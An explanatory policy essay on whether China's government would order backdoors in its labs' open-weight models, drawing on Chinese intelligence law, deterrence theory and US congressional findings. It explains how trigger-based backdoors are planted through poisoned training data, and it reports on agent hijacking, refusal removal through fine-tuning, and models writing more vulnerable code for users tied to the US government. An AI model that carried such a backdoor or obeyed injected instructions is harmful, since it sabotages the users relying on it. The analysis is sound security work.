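# Would Beijing risk China's open-source AI reputation by planting backdoors in its models?

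## Open-weight models, backdoors and who could order one

Chinese companies publish some of the world's most widely used AI models free to download, and China's government promotes the practice as a source of influence abroad. That influence depends on trust, because a bank or ministry that builds on a Chinese model assumes that nobody has tampered with it. The government could misuse that trust if it ordered a lab to hide harmful behaviour in a model before release. It could perhaps do so only once, since users who found out would have reason to drop other Chinese models too. Nobody has publicly documented such tampering in a major Chinese model. Whether Beijing could arrange it, and through whom, depends on what the labs release, who owns them and which officials have power over them.

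### What an open-weight release contains

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what text it produces for a given input. A lab trains the model by running it over huge amounts of text and gradually adjusting the weights to improve its output. Anyone can download the finished weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and modify them. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) compared four leading Chinese model families and found that all four came with weights, code and the architecture (the plan of how the numbers fit together), under licences that allow almost any use. Developers seldom release the training data or the code for the stages of training. Many people in the field think a release without those should not be called "open source", though Chinese officials use the term for open-weight releases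 too.

The missing training data matter because inspecting a model's weights shows little about how it will behave. Anyone can open the file for R1, the model that made the Hangzhou lab DeepSeek famous in January 2025, and print all 671 billion parameters. A programmer who suspects a hidden function in ordinary software can search the source code for the instructions behind it, but a model's behaviours aren't written as separate instructions. Each weight contributes slightly to many outputs, and any one behaviour comes from a very large number of weights acting together. Researchers can trace some behaviours to patterns inside a model, but they cannot list everything it learned in training. People mostly learn what a model does by running it, which shows only how it responds to the inputs they try.

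### Backdoors, censorship and data collection

A backdoor is harmful behaviour that someone deliberately trains into a model and that stays hidden until a particular input, called the trigger, sets it off. The trigger can be a word, a date, a topic or a situation. To plant a backdoor, someone with access to the training process mixes examples that pair the trigger with the harmful behaviour into a much larger set of ordinary examples, and training fits the model's weights to both. For example, a coding model might write sound programs for nearly everyone but leave a subtle security hole whenever a request mentions the network of one country's defence ministry. Testers who never mentioned that network would not see the flaw.

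A backdoor in a model's weights can do harm only through what the model writes, such as the flawed program in the example, or through tools, because a file of weights cannot open a connection to Beijing by itself. Many users now run models as agents, connecting them to software that can run code, send messages or change files. A backdoored agent could copy documents out of a network without anyone first installing a flawed program.

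Political censorship is also stored in a model's weights and copied with them, so people often confuse it with backdoors. But the Chinese government requires censorship openly. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites Chinese rules that require AI systems to "reflect socialist core values" and to refuse content that "subverts state power". The results are also visible to users. A Chinese model asked what happened around Tiananmen Square in June 1989 may decline to answer or repeat the official account. Censorship shows that Chinese labs already train models to the state's specification, but it is weak evidence that they would do so secretly and against their own customers.

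A developer can collect users' data without tampering with the model. In a hosted service, the developer runs the model on its own servers, and users reach it through an app or a paid interface. An accountant who pastes a client's tax return into a chatbot hosted in China has sent the return to a company there. If she ran the same model from downloaded weights on her office computer, the return would stay in the office. Lawyers interviewed for *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?* (Yang, 2019) thought a Chinese company would find it especially hard to refuse the authorities data stored in China. The state therefore already has a simpler way than a backdoor to get app users' data. A backdoor would mainly add access to the data of people who downloaded the weights to keep it private.

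### The champion labs

Four developers carry most of the country's reputation in open-weight models.

Alibaba, the publicly traded e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models through its cloud subsidiary. It is by far the largest of the four companies and sells cloud services to customers who adopt the models.

DeepSeek began in 2023 as an offshoot of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that it rose with little or no direct state support and gained high-level political recognition only afterwards, when Premier Li Qiang invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a government symposium. In June 2026 it took outside money for the first time, about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion). Jiang and Chen report in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip* that Liang supplied about 20 billion of that himself and kept control. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said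 to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, name a state fund, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, among the backers. The news site Catenaa reports that only this fund holds direct equity with a vote, while the other investors joined a partnership that Liang runs.

Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is a private start-up backed by the technology giants Alibaba and Tencent. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, makes the GLM models and has the closest formal ties to the state. It came out of Tsinghua University, and its investors include state entities as well as Alibaba and Tencent. According to Jiang and Chen, investors valued Moonshot at $30 billion and Zhipu at $95 billion by mid-2026. The owners of both companies therefore have a lot to lose from a scandal.

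Shareholdings are a poor guide to control, though. Meinhardt and colleagues mention reports that some DeepSeek executives faced travel restrictions when the state had no known stake in the company. They also point to the crackdown on technology platforms that began in late 2020 as a sign of how far the government will go to make private technology firms obey.

### Which state bodies have power over a release

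"Beijing" is shorthand for several bodies of the party-state (the Communist Party and the government it directs) that have some power over a Chinese AI lab. The ones that promote open models are different from the ones that would want a backdoor.

The State Council, China's cabinet, sets the general direction. Its 2017 AI plan promoted open source, and its "AI Plus" initiative of 2025 pushes adoption across the economy. The council could also turn against open releases. Meinhardt and colleagues saw no sign in December 2025 that this was imminent, but thought a serious AI accident or a national security threat might bring quick restrictions.

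Of all these bodies, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has the most detailed published powers over AI products. Developers must enter their public-facing products in its registry, supply documentation and pass a security assessment before deployment. Remler adds that rules from 2022 and 2023 give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. That access could teach an official a lot about how a lab builds its models, which would help anyone planning to interfere with one. But a right to inspect a model does not amount to a right to alter it. The 2023 rules also cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so a lab that only posted weights on a foreign website would fall outside them. The champion labs all offer their models in China too, which gives the regulator authority over them.

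Less is publicly known about the two economic ministries. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology shapes industrial policy and technical standards, and it co-issued the 2023 rules. The Ministry of Commerce administers the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export without permission. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to that catalogue, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of the video app TikTok. The ministry could in principle use the same catalogue to stop a lab from publishing weights abroad. The two ministries can use these powers to help or hold up a release, but they would be an odd way to change a model secretly.

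A backdoor would more plausibly start with an intelligence service. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for Sweden's national research centre on China, describes two chains of command. The Ministry of State Security runs civilian intelligence. Military intelligence belongs to the People's Liberation Army and answers to the Central Military Commission, which also decides on cooperation between civilian and military intelligence. The army has a further claim on the labs through "military-civil fusion", a national strategy to make civilian technology available for military use. Remler concedes that practical obstacles slow this strategy, but argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political freedom to refuse the party.

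Article 3 of China's intelligence law formally puts a central national security leadership above all of these bodies, to coordinate intelligence work and decide its major questions. In practice, this leadership is a party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. The commission could weigh the reputation of Chinese AI against the value of covert access, meaning secretly collecting information from foreign users' systems or disrupting them. Nothing public shows whether a plan to subvert a model would count as a major question, or whether an intelligence service could go ahead without asking the commission.

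### What the National Intelligence Law requires

Most claims that a Chinese lab would have to cooperate are based on the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). In translation, Article 7 obliges every organisation and every citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with" the state's intelligence work, as the law provides, and to keep secret what they know of it. It also promises state protection for those who help. Article 8, however, requires intelligence work itself to follow the law, respect human rights and safeguard the "legitimate rights and interests of individuals and organizations".

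Other articles make these two enforceable. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies require the "necessary support, assistance and cooperation". Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs intelligence work risks dismissal, prosecution or up to fifteen days' detention, and Article 29 sets similar penalties for leaking secrets about that work. An engineer who discovered a state backdoor in a model would therefore commit an offence by warning the model's users.

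*Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017) argued soon after the law passed that it moved citizens' duties from "defense" to "offense". An earlier counter-espionage law had obliged people to help stop foreign spies, whereas this one obliges them to help China's own. Tanner also noted that the law defines neither "intelligence work" nor "obstruct" and grants no right to refuse. A May 2017 draft listed "enterprises" among those with a duty to help, but the final text has only "organizations". Tanner counts this among the revisions that softened the law, while Carlsson reads it as a deliberate choice to cover every type of organisation.

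None of this mentions altering a product, and the closest thing to a debate on that point concerned Huawei. In 2018 the company gave American regulators a 37-page opinion from a Chinese law firm, Zhong Lun. According to Yang's summary, the firm said that no Chinese law empowers the authorities to demand a backdoor, that agents cannot compel a company to act against its legitimate interests, and that Huawei's foreign subsidiaries are outside the law's territorial reach. China's foreign ministry also denied that state institutions require backdoors. Critics questioned how independent the advice was. According to Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy*, Zhong Lun's managing partner was also a deputy party secretary, and a supporting review by the London firm Clifford Chance included a disclaimer that it was not a legal opinion on Chinese law.

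The territorial argument, whatever its merits for Huawei, would do little for an AI lab, because the labs train their models in China. The argument from legitimate interests fits a lab rather well, since an order to sabotage its main product could ruin it, but the lab would have trouble enforcing those interests. A partner at a Chinese law firm told Yang that China has no path for litigating such a refusal, and she found no public example of a company that had resisted a request for data except by leaving the country. Those precedents concern handing over information, and the law on compelled changes to a product remains untested.

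American officials resolved the doubt against Huawei. *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020), the order in which the FCC, the US telecoms regulator, barred federal subsidies for Huawei equipment, found the statute too vague to support a limited reading. The FCC had little confidence in Chinese courts, whose chief justice had publicly rejected judicial independence, and it noted that Huawei's own legal expert had set political realities aside. It also quoted Jerome Cohen, a scholar of Chinese law at New York University, who saw no way for Huawei to resist an order from the party. The FCC was arguing for exclusion and needed to show only a risk, so its finding is far from proof that Beijing had ever given such an order.

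A narrower reading has serious support. Jeremy Daum, writing for China Law Translate in 2024, doubted that the drafters meant Article 7 to demand active participation in spying. The penalties are for obstruction, and Article 11 says the information agencies should gather is about foreign-backed threats to China. Hoffman and Kania (2018), in *Huawei and the ambiguity of China’s intelligence and counter-espionage laws*, weaken the point about penalties by quoting a rule that treats refusing legally required assistance in counter-espionage work as intent to obstruct. Daum also accepted that a direct request from the security services would be hard to resist, whatever the statute meant.

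A backdoor that collects information fits the text of the 2017 law better than one that disrupts a foreign system, because the opening articles describe intelligence as information for decision-makers. An order for sabotage would have to rest on political power instead, though that may be a small obstacle. Carlsson argues that the duty to help comes from power relations and custom, and that it existed long before the law codified it. If she is right, the law is little guide to whether a lab could refuse, and repealing it would change little.

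An intelligence service might not need the lab's consent. The FCC cites a 2012 congressional investigation of Huawei, which warned that Chinese intelligence could recruit technicians or managers without involving the company's leadership. Article 12 of the intelligence law expressly allows agencies to form cooperative relations with individuals. In an AI lab, the useful recruit would be someone who prepares training data or has access to the weights before publication. Liang Wenfeng could then unknowingly publish a compromised model even if he sincerely wanted to protect DeepSeek's reputation.

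## The case that Beijing would protect its labs' credibility

An intelligence service that recruited someone inside a lab would still answer to leaders with other interests. The case for restraint is that those leaders would lose too much from a backdoor to allow one. It runs as follows:

1. Beijing values the influence that freely downloadable Chinese models bring.
2. That influence rests on foreign users trusting the models.
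3. One proven backdoor would damage trust in every Chinese lab, including those that had nothing to do with it.
4. Beijing knows this.
5. So Beijing has reason to leave the models alone, and to stop its own agencies from tampering with them.

The argument requires only that Beijing consider its own losses, not that it care about foreigners' privacy. Its conclusion is fairly weak, because a government with a reason not to plant backdoors may have a stronger reason to plant them.

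Nobody appears to have published the whole argument. Graham Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) comes closest. Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, thinks people who build on Chinese models might view China more favorably and buy more from its cloud companies. He also thinks a cyber catastrophe could damage China's international reputation if people held a Chinese model responsible, and he compares this to the recriminations over Covid. But he is writing about whether Beijing will restrict open releases. He considers criminals and hostile states misusing a model, and doesn't discuss backdoors. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* (2025) covered both soft power and deliberately planted vulnerabilities, but not whether concern for soft power might keep Beijing from planting them.

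### Entanglement

The theory behind the argument comes from Joseph Nye, the Harvard political scientist who coined the term "soft power". His *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) describes four things that can keep a state from doing harm through computer networks. Punishment is the threat of retaliation, such as American sanctions on a lab whose model turned out to be compromised. Denial means defences good enough to make the attack a waste of effort. Norms deter a state because breaking a rule that others accept would damage its reputation. Entanglement means the two sides depend on each other, so a successful attack would also seriously hurt the attacker. An entangled state may hold back even when the target has no defences and cannot retaliate.

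The main argument for restraint is entanglement, meaning that planting backdoors would also hurt China. If a backdoor were discovered, foreign companies would drop Chinese models to protect themselves, and Chinese cloud providers would lose those companies' business, even if nobody threatened Beijing.

Nye's categories don't fit a backdoor perfectly, though, because both entanglement and norms apply. He puts damage to a country's soft power under norms, and he says that norms, unlike entanglement, work only if people know roughly who was responsible. Everyone knows that Alibaba publishes Qwen, so Alibaba would lose customers over a backdoor in Qwen no matter who planted it. For the damage to reach DeepSeek and Moonshot as well, users would have to suspect the Chinese state rather than one dishonest engineer. That suspicion would come easily, because many foreign officials already believe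 that China's intelligence law prevents any Chinese lab from refusing an order.

Nye also quotes the deterrence theorist Glenn Snyder, who wrote in 1961 that an aggressor may hold back for fear of losing "political standing, with uncommitted countries". Beijing would least want to alarm governments that have not settled on American or Chinese AI.

In one of Nye's examples, the prospect of harm to China itself restrained its military. In 2009 the People's Liberation Army urged the government to sell some of its large dollar holdings to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. China's central bank pointed out that the sale would cost China dearly, and the government sided with the bank. Similarly, if an intelligence service proposed a backdoor, the ministries that promote Chinese AI might talk the leadership out of it.

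That analogy holds only if the ministries find out about the backdoor. The central bank could object to the dollar sale because it knew of the proposal. An intelligence service would keep a backdoor secret from nearly everyone, including the officials whose policy it endangered. Nye suggests that some of the army's cyber units may see the costs of an attack differently from China's economic bodies. Restraint would depend on a standing rule against tampering with the labs' models, or on the party's national security commission learning of the plan and considering the economic bodies' interests itself. There is no public evidence of either.

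### An offer to be inspected

Foreign customers have been suspicious of Chinese technology for years. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist writing in the Taipei Times in September 2026, sums up the Chinese labs' pitch to them as "You do not have to trust us." Customers can download the weights, run them inside their own network and test them.

Some customers check Chinese models before using them. Thorbecke reports that the Swedish Defence Research Agency examined DeepSeek's models in 2026 and found no technical backdoors. The agency said Swedish authorities could use the models after a local security analysis and some modification, but advised against using DeepSeek's own website and app. Cognition, a San Francisco start-up that sells coding agents to banks and government agencies, built one of its main models on Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Cognition retrained the model, tested the result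 for propaganda and security flaws, and found it in line with leading American models.

Privacy is a large part of the appeal of Chinese open-weight models. Pierre Baque, who runs the design software company Neural Concept, told Nikkei Asia that many Western manufacturers use them because they don't trust OpenAI or Anthropic with critical data. "The Chinese cannot spy on you through a model that you host," he said in the August 2026 article, which KrASIA republished. A backdoor that collected data would prove him wrong and hurt the customers who had been most careful with their data.

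The offer also makes it more likely that a scandal at one lab would spread to the others. All four champion labs publish weights that outsiders can test. If a government agency cleared a DeepSeek model and someone later found a backdoor in it, customers would doubt both DeepSeek and the tests, including the similar tests they had relied on to clear Kimi and Qwen. The labs also could not quietly remove the backdoor. A company can replace a model on its own servers overnight, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of others have already copied, including foreign intelligence agencies with time to study them.

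Still, testing can't fully support the claim "you do not have to trust us", because testers may never find a hidden trigger. Thorbecke doesn't call Chinese AI inherently trustworthy or predict that Beijing would leave it alone.

One case offers weak evidence of how customers react to bad news. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with security flaws when prompts mentioned subjects such as Tibet or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Cognition still built on a Chinese model, after testing newer models for the same behaviour and finding no meaningful difference. This suggests that customers will tolerate a suspicious result they can check for themselves, but proof that the Chinese state had planted a backdoor would be much harder for them to overlook.

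### A pledge against backdoors

China has officially opposed backdoors since September 2020, when its foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed international rules on data. TechRadar noted that the proposal came a month after Washington announced its Clean Network programme, which aimed to keep untrusted suppliers out of telecoms, cloud services and apps.

The *Global Initiative on Data Security* (2020), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, links the security of technology supply chains to "boosting users' confidence". Under the initiative, suppliers should not install backdoors to "illegally obtain users' data, control or manipulate users' systems and devices". They should also not exploit users' dependence on their products, and should promptly tell users about serious vulnerabilities.

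The rule on backdoors applies to companies, and nothing in the text expressly forbids a government from ordering one. Other clauses cover some of what a government might do with a backdoor. States should oppose the theft of important data from other countries' critical infrastructure, and they should not use companies or individuals to obtain data located in another country without that country's permission. A Chinese agency that used a lab's model to copy files from a foreign ministry would break the rule on obtaining data located abroad.

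The word "illegally" leaves Chinese officials room to argue that their own intelligence law made an operation lawful. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson used a similar qualification in February 2025, after several South Korean ministries blocked DeepSeek. He said that China had never required companies to collect or store data "in an illegal manner", and never would, according to Global Times' *China has never demanded enterprises collect data illegally* (2025).

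One objection is that such pledges are easy to make. The 2020 initiative provides for no inspections or penalties. DigiChina, a Stanford project that follows Chinese technology policy, found that Chinese officials' efforts to promote the initiative slowed notably in 2021. States have also broken firmer promises. Nye notes that the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons in the 1970s despite a treaty against them, although the treaty had only weak verification provisions.

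The closest Chinese precedent is Xi Jinping's promise to Barack Obama in September 2015 that neither government would use hacking to steal companies' secrets for economic advantage. China had previously refused to distinguish commercial espionage from other kinds. Nye attributes the change to pressure from the United States, which had indicted five Chinese army officers and was threatening sanctions. But he says only that China changed its stated policy "and perhaps its behavior as well". Nobody has applied comparable pressure over the 2020 initiative.

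The pledge is therefore poor evidence that Beijing would refrain from planting backdoors, and better evidence that Chinese diplomats knew foreign buyers were worried about them. The case for restraint doesn't depend on Beijing's sincerity, because customers would leave if anyone found a backdoor, whether or not China had promised anything.

### What Beijing did to Nvidia

Chinese officials have shown that they understand backdoor accusations well by making one against Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with American export limits. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator demanded an explanation of the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and supporting documents.

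The regulator's notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It also cited unnamed American experts who said Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It gave no technical evidence that the H20 contained either feature. Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors.

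The legal penalties were trivial. Geopolitechs points out that a summons is not a penalty, and puts the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. The threat to Nvidia's sales was much larger, as the case of the American chipmaker Micron had shown. In May 2023 the same regulator ruled that Micron had failed a security review. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its chips, and many companies outside critical infrastructure became wary of Micron too.

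Nvidia's denials did little good. A commentator at the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, asked how he could trust the company, and Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust* quoted his demand for "convincing security proofs". Many outlets presented this as the newspaper's own verdict, but the China Media Project pointed out that it was a chatty post on the paper's WeChat account, without the standing of an official party commentary. Nvidia published another denial in English and Chinese, but The Daily Star's *China’s Nvidia pushback is only just beginning* reported that another attack on the H20 soon followed. According to ThePrint, discussion on Chinese social media had by then moved from one chip to whether China could trust American technology at all.

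This is the best available evidence that Beijing knows how much a backdoor could hurt its labs. Its regulator made an accusation without publishing proof, and suspicion spread from a single product to a whole country's technology. The analogy is limited because Chinese companies have strong reasons to follow their government's cues, while a bank in Brazil or Germany would make up its own mind. Beijing also had other motives for discouraging purchases from Nvidia, including its wish to rely on Chinese chips.

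The intelligence services also understand backdoors. Ten days before the summons, the Ministry of State Security warned on WeChat that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips, devices or software and activate them with particular signals. This is somewhat reassuring, but officials who believe that foreign governments already do this may see little reason to hold back themselves.

### Replies to American warnings

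By 2026 each government was warning its companies about the other's AI. The Next Web's *China and the US are now warning against each other’s AI* reports that in July China's industry ministry said Claude Code, a coding agent from the American company Anthropic, had a "security back-door vulnerability" and could send users' data to a remote server without their consent. The ministry told users to uninstall or upgrade the affected versions. The same week, a Chinese embassy spokesperson dismissed American concerns about Chinese models as "malicious smears".

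Chinese state media treat talk of backdoors as a way to hurt Chinese AI. *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (Gao and Huang, 2026), an article in the party tabloid Global Times, cites an Axios report on discussions in Washington, in which a source described a plan to highlight potential backdoors in Chinese models instead of banning them. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the reporters that the United States wanted a "chilling effect", so that companies would avoid Chinese models of their own accord. If suspicion alone could do that, a proven backdoor would do far more damage, and China would have caused it. Neither the reporters nor the researchers draw that conclusion, since they treat the security claims as American propaganda.

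The usual Chinese reply is that critics have no evidence. In October 2026, OpenAI's finance chief advised businesses to prefer Western models for cybersecurity. In response, Global Times' *OpenAI CFO’s claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (2026) quoted an expert who said nobody can judge a model's security by where its developer is based. The public record on backdoors supports this reply, as Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* noted in July. But one confirmed case would ruin this defence for every lab that uses it.

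The government has also publicly defended the labs. American officials accuse Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a rival's model. In July the Commerce Ministry answered that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged Washington not to cut off Chinese open models, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). In September it promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against the labs, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Those statements concern copying, not backdoors, but they would make it harder for Beijing to disown a lab after a scandal.

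### Valuing trust while expecting to get away with it

The points so far concern how much Beijing would lose if someone exposed a backdoor, but a government can take that loss very seriously and still go ahead because it expects nobody to find out. This objection is more serious than the one that pledges are easy to make. It also separates backdoors from Nye's example of the dollar holdings, since selling the dollars would have hurt China as soon as the sale began, while a backdoor would not damage its reputation until someone discovered it.

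A government that weighs only the value of covert access against the risk of exposure has reason to refrain when the chance of exposure multiplied by the resulting loss is greater than the value of the access. If it puts that chance at one in two, the loss has to be more than twice the value of the access to deter it. At one in twenty, the loss has to be more than twenty times the value. The Nvidia affair suggests that Beijing would expect the loss to be large, but it doesn't show how likely Beijing thinks exposure is.

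Nye's partial answer is that a government that attacks in secret cannot be sure how good the other side's forensics and intelligence are. After North Korea hacked Sony Pictures in 2014, many technical experts doubted the American account of who was responsible. They became less sceptical when a press leak suggested that the United States had already been inside North Korea's networks. A foreign agency could similarly learn of a Chinese backdoor by spying on the people who planned it, even if it found nothing in the model. Beijing would have to trust its intelligence service's secrecy as well as the quality of the backdoor, and the officials best placed to judge both work for the service that wants the operation.

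## The case that Beijing would spend that credibility on covert access

An intelligence service that wanted a backdoor could make its own case to China's leaders, and some American politicians assume it would persuade them. One is Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman who sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. He told Politico, in remarks that Lawfare repeated, that CrowdStrike's findings on R1 showed that the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal to undermine our national security".

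Remler argues that the party treats sovereignty, security and development as non-negotiable core interests. He says it tolerates no independent centres of power, so "any company can function as an instrument of state power", and that it welcomes the spread of Chinese models because "diffusion extends the party's reach rather than diminishes it".

The case for a backdoor follows easily from three premises: the leadership cares more about the party's security than about a lab's sales, the lab cannot refuse an order, and every new foreign user gives Chinese intelligence another possible way in. On this view, a lab's reputation is valuable mainly because it gets the lab's models into places Chinese spies cannot otherwise reach. Remler doesn't go quite that far. He writes about what the party could do with Chinese models, and backdoors are a small part of his argument.

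### Direct use and spread

Remler thinks Chinese AI threatens the United States in two ways. First, the Chinese state uses the models itself. Second, foreigners adopt the models and come to depend on them, which benefits the party whether or not anyone directs their spread.

There is good evidence that China's security services readily use models from the country's champion AI labs. Procurement records show the People's Liberation Army adopting models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, in some cases for intelligence work. Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company with military and intelligence clients, describe a system built on DeepSeek that profiles people and runs influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. But in both cases someone ran a model for their own purposes, and nobody altered the weights that foreigners download, so a Brazilian bank that dislikes what GoLaxy does with DeepSeek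 can still trust its own copy.

Hosted services are better suited to covert access than published weights. Remler points out that customers have no technical way to verify that they are getting the advertised model, or that nobody has changed its answers on the way. An agency could have a provider serve a doctored model to one foreign ministry for an afternoon and then switch back. Published weights don't allow that, since everyone who downloads them gets the same file and keeps it.

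Remler argues that running a model locally does not remove the danger, because the model keeps its weaknesses wherever it runs. He accepts that local use keeps data out of China and that some uses are riskier than others. But he adds that harmless uses can become sensitive, for example when a start-up's code ends up with a defence contractor.

### Harm that needs no order

Much of Remler's case does not depend on Beijing ordering anything. He argues that the spread of Chinese models gives China's intelligence services more to exploit "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

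His main example is agent hijacking, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the material an agent is working on. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, found that DeepSeek agents were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded malware and gave away login details. Any attacker can exploit this weakness, and nothing suggests that DeepSeek created it on purpose.

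Chinese agencies have one advantage over other attackers. Under rules from 2021, Chinese companies must report security vulnerabilities to the government before disclosing them publicly. Remler describes the gap between what developers know and what users know as an "attractive lever" for the party. If the authorities learned of a flaw in Alibaba's Qwen this way, an intelligence service could use it against foreign users until someone fixed it. If anyone noticed, Alibaba could truthfully say the flaw was a bug.

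The more Beijing can get from hosted services and accidental flaws, the less it would gain from planting a backdoor. Of the three, only a backdoor, if discovered, could prove that the state had sabotaged its own exports. A backdoor would still have some appeal, because its trigger might stay secret for years, whereas rival spies can find an accidental flaw and developers can fix it.

### The House investigation

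The most official statement of the American worry is a 50-page joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published on 20 November 2026. The committees spent seven months studying how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings, held closed roundtables with officials, industry representatives and academics, and consulted leading American AI developers, who compete with the Chinese labs.

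The committees had a legal argument from the start. In its April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote that Chinese law compels companies to give the public security authorities "technical support and assistance" on request. That wording comes somewhat closer to covering changes to a product than the intelligence law's general duty to cooperate does, but it still includes no mention of sabotage.

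The three companies' answers show why an intelligence service might value such access. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a customised version of Qwen handles about 80,000 conversations a day with Airbnb's guests and hosts, on servers in the United States. Anysphere built its flagship model on one from Moonshot, but this became public only after an outside developer recognised Moonshot's model. If someone had hidden a behaviour in that model and it had survived Anysphere's own training, it would have reached programmers who did not know they were using Chinese AI.

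#### The comparison with Huawei

The two chairmen compare Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House Intelligence Committee warned about it in 2012, but carriers, mostly small rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to trace than radios on a tower, since anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

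This comparison is mainly about acting too late and doesn't depend on whether Huawei ever spied for Beijing. The committees' main accusation against China's open-model strategy is also about dependence. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the press release announcing the findings, accused Beijing of trying to get American companies "addicted" to Chinese models.

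Huawei's history supports the case that Beijing would risk its credibility in one respect, because years of official warnings did not stop carriers from buying its equipment. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, predicting that companies will likewise "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost" when they choose AI models. If he is right, Beijing would lose fewer customers in a scandal than the case for restraint assumes. But the carriers ignored warnings about what Huawei might do, and proof that a supplier had sabotaged its product would be harder to ignore. Many companies could also act on that proof quickly. DoorDash told the committees that it could move most of its uses of Chinese models to other models almost immediately,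 although replacing one built into a larger system might take six months.

#### The fifth finding

The committees' fifth finding bears most closely on backdoors. In it, the committees warn that the risks grow with the abilities of Chinese models, and that the models' behavior and security can vary "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". That description would fit a backdoor, but it would equally fit an accidental flaw that testers missed, and the finding contains no accusation that anyone planted anything.

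Bot Mutiny describes two kinds of evidence. The first concerns misuse by outsiders. The newest Zhipu model can build complete cyber exploits on its own, and for about $4,400 someone could cut the share of harmful requests it refuses from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. This is alarming, but it has no bearing on whether the model would act against the person running it. The second kind does, and consists of research like CrowdStrike's on R1, which linked politically sensitive prompts to less secure code. The report also has a classified annex, so the committees may know more than they have published.

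Two other tests in 2026 examined whether the user's identity affected the security of the code. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for an American organisation than for a Chinese one. When the supposed customer was a US defence contractor, the code was 19 percent more likely to be hackable. The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) describes a test of four Chinese models, three of which wrote more vulnerable code for users who appeared to work for the US government. One of them produced 130 percent more vulnerabilities. The only American model tested showed no such pattern, but a single model is a weak basis for comparison, and Booz Allen is itself a large government contractor.

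Worse code for American officials is roughly what a backdoor triggered by the user's identity would look like from outside. The results could also be a side effect of political training. A model that has learned to treat some subjects as hostile might do poorer work whenever they come up, and Remler allows that some politically slanted behaviour may emerge unintentionally from patterns in the training data. A side effect seems more likely for Qwen3-Coder, because an intelligence service would want a specific, reliable flaw that it knows how to exploit. A 19 percent increase in ordinary mistakes would mostly help whichever hacker found them first.

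### Standards instead of bans

People who take the threat of backdoors seriously disagree about what to do. According to Bot Mutiny, the committees want to bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow exceptions, and from high-risk uses in critical infrastructure. Ryan Fedasiuk, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute and a former State Department adviser, opposes a general ban.

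In *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, Fedasiuk (2026) warns that companies building on unchecked Chinese models inherit any "deliberately engineered backdoors" in those models. He cites research by Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute in which as few as 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters. But he describes this as a problem with AI in general. Someone with no link to Beijing could publish poisoned text and wait for a lab to collect it, so a backdoor in a Chinese model might not be China's work.

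He thinks a ban would fail because dozens of sites offer copies of DeepSeek and Qwen, and that it would also cover thousands of adapted models whose makers have nothing to do with Chinese intelligence. He would rather require documents showing where a model came from, automatic scans for known signs of poisoning, and minimum safety scores for models that American cloud companies distribute. But he thinks federal contractors and others who handle sensitive government information should not use AI that processes data on servers located in hostile countries or accessible to them.

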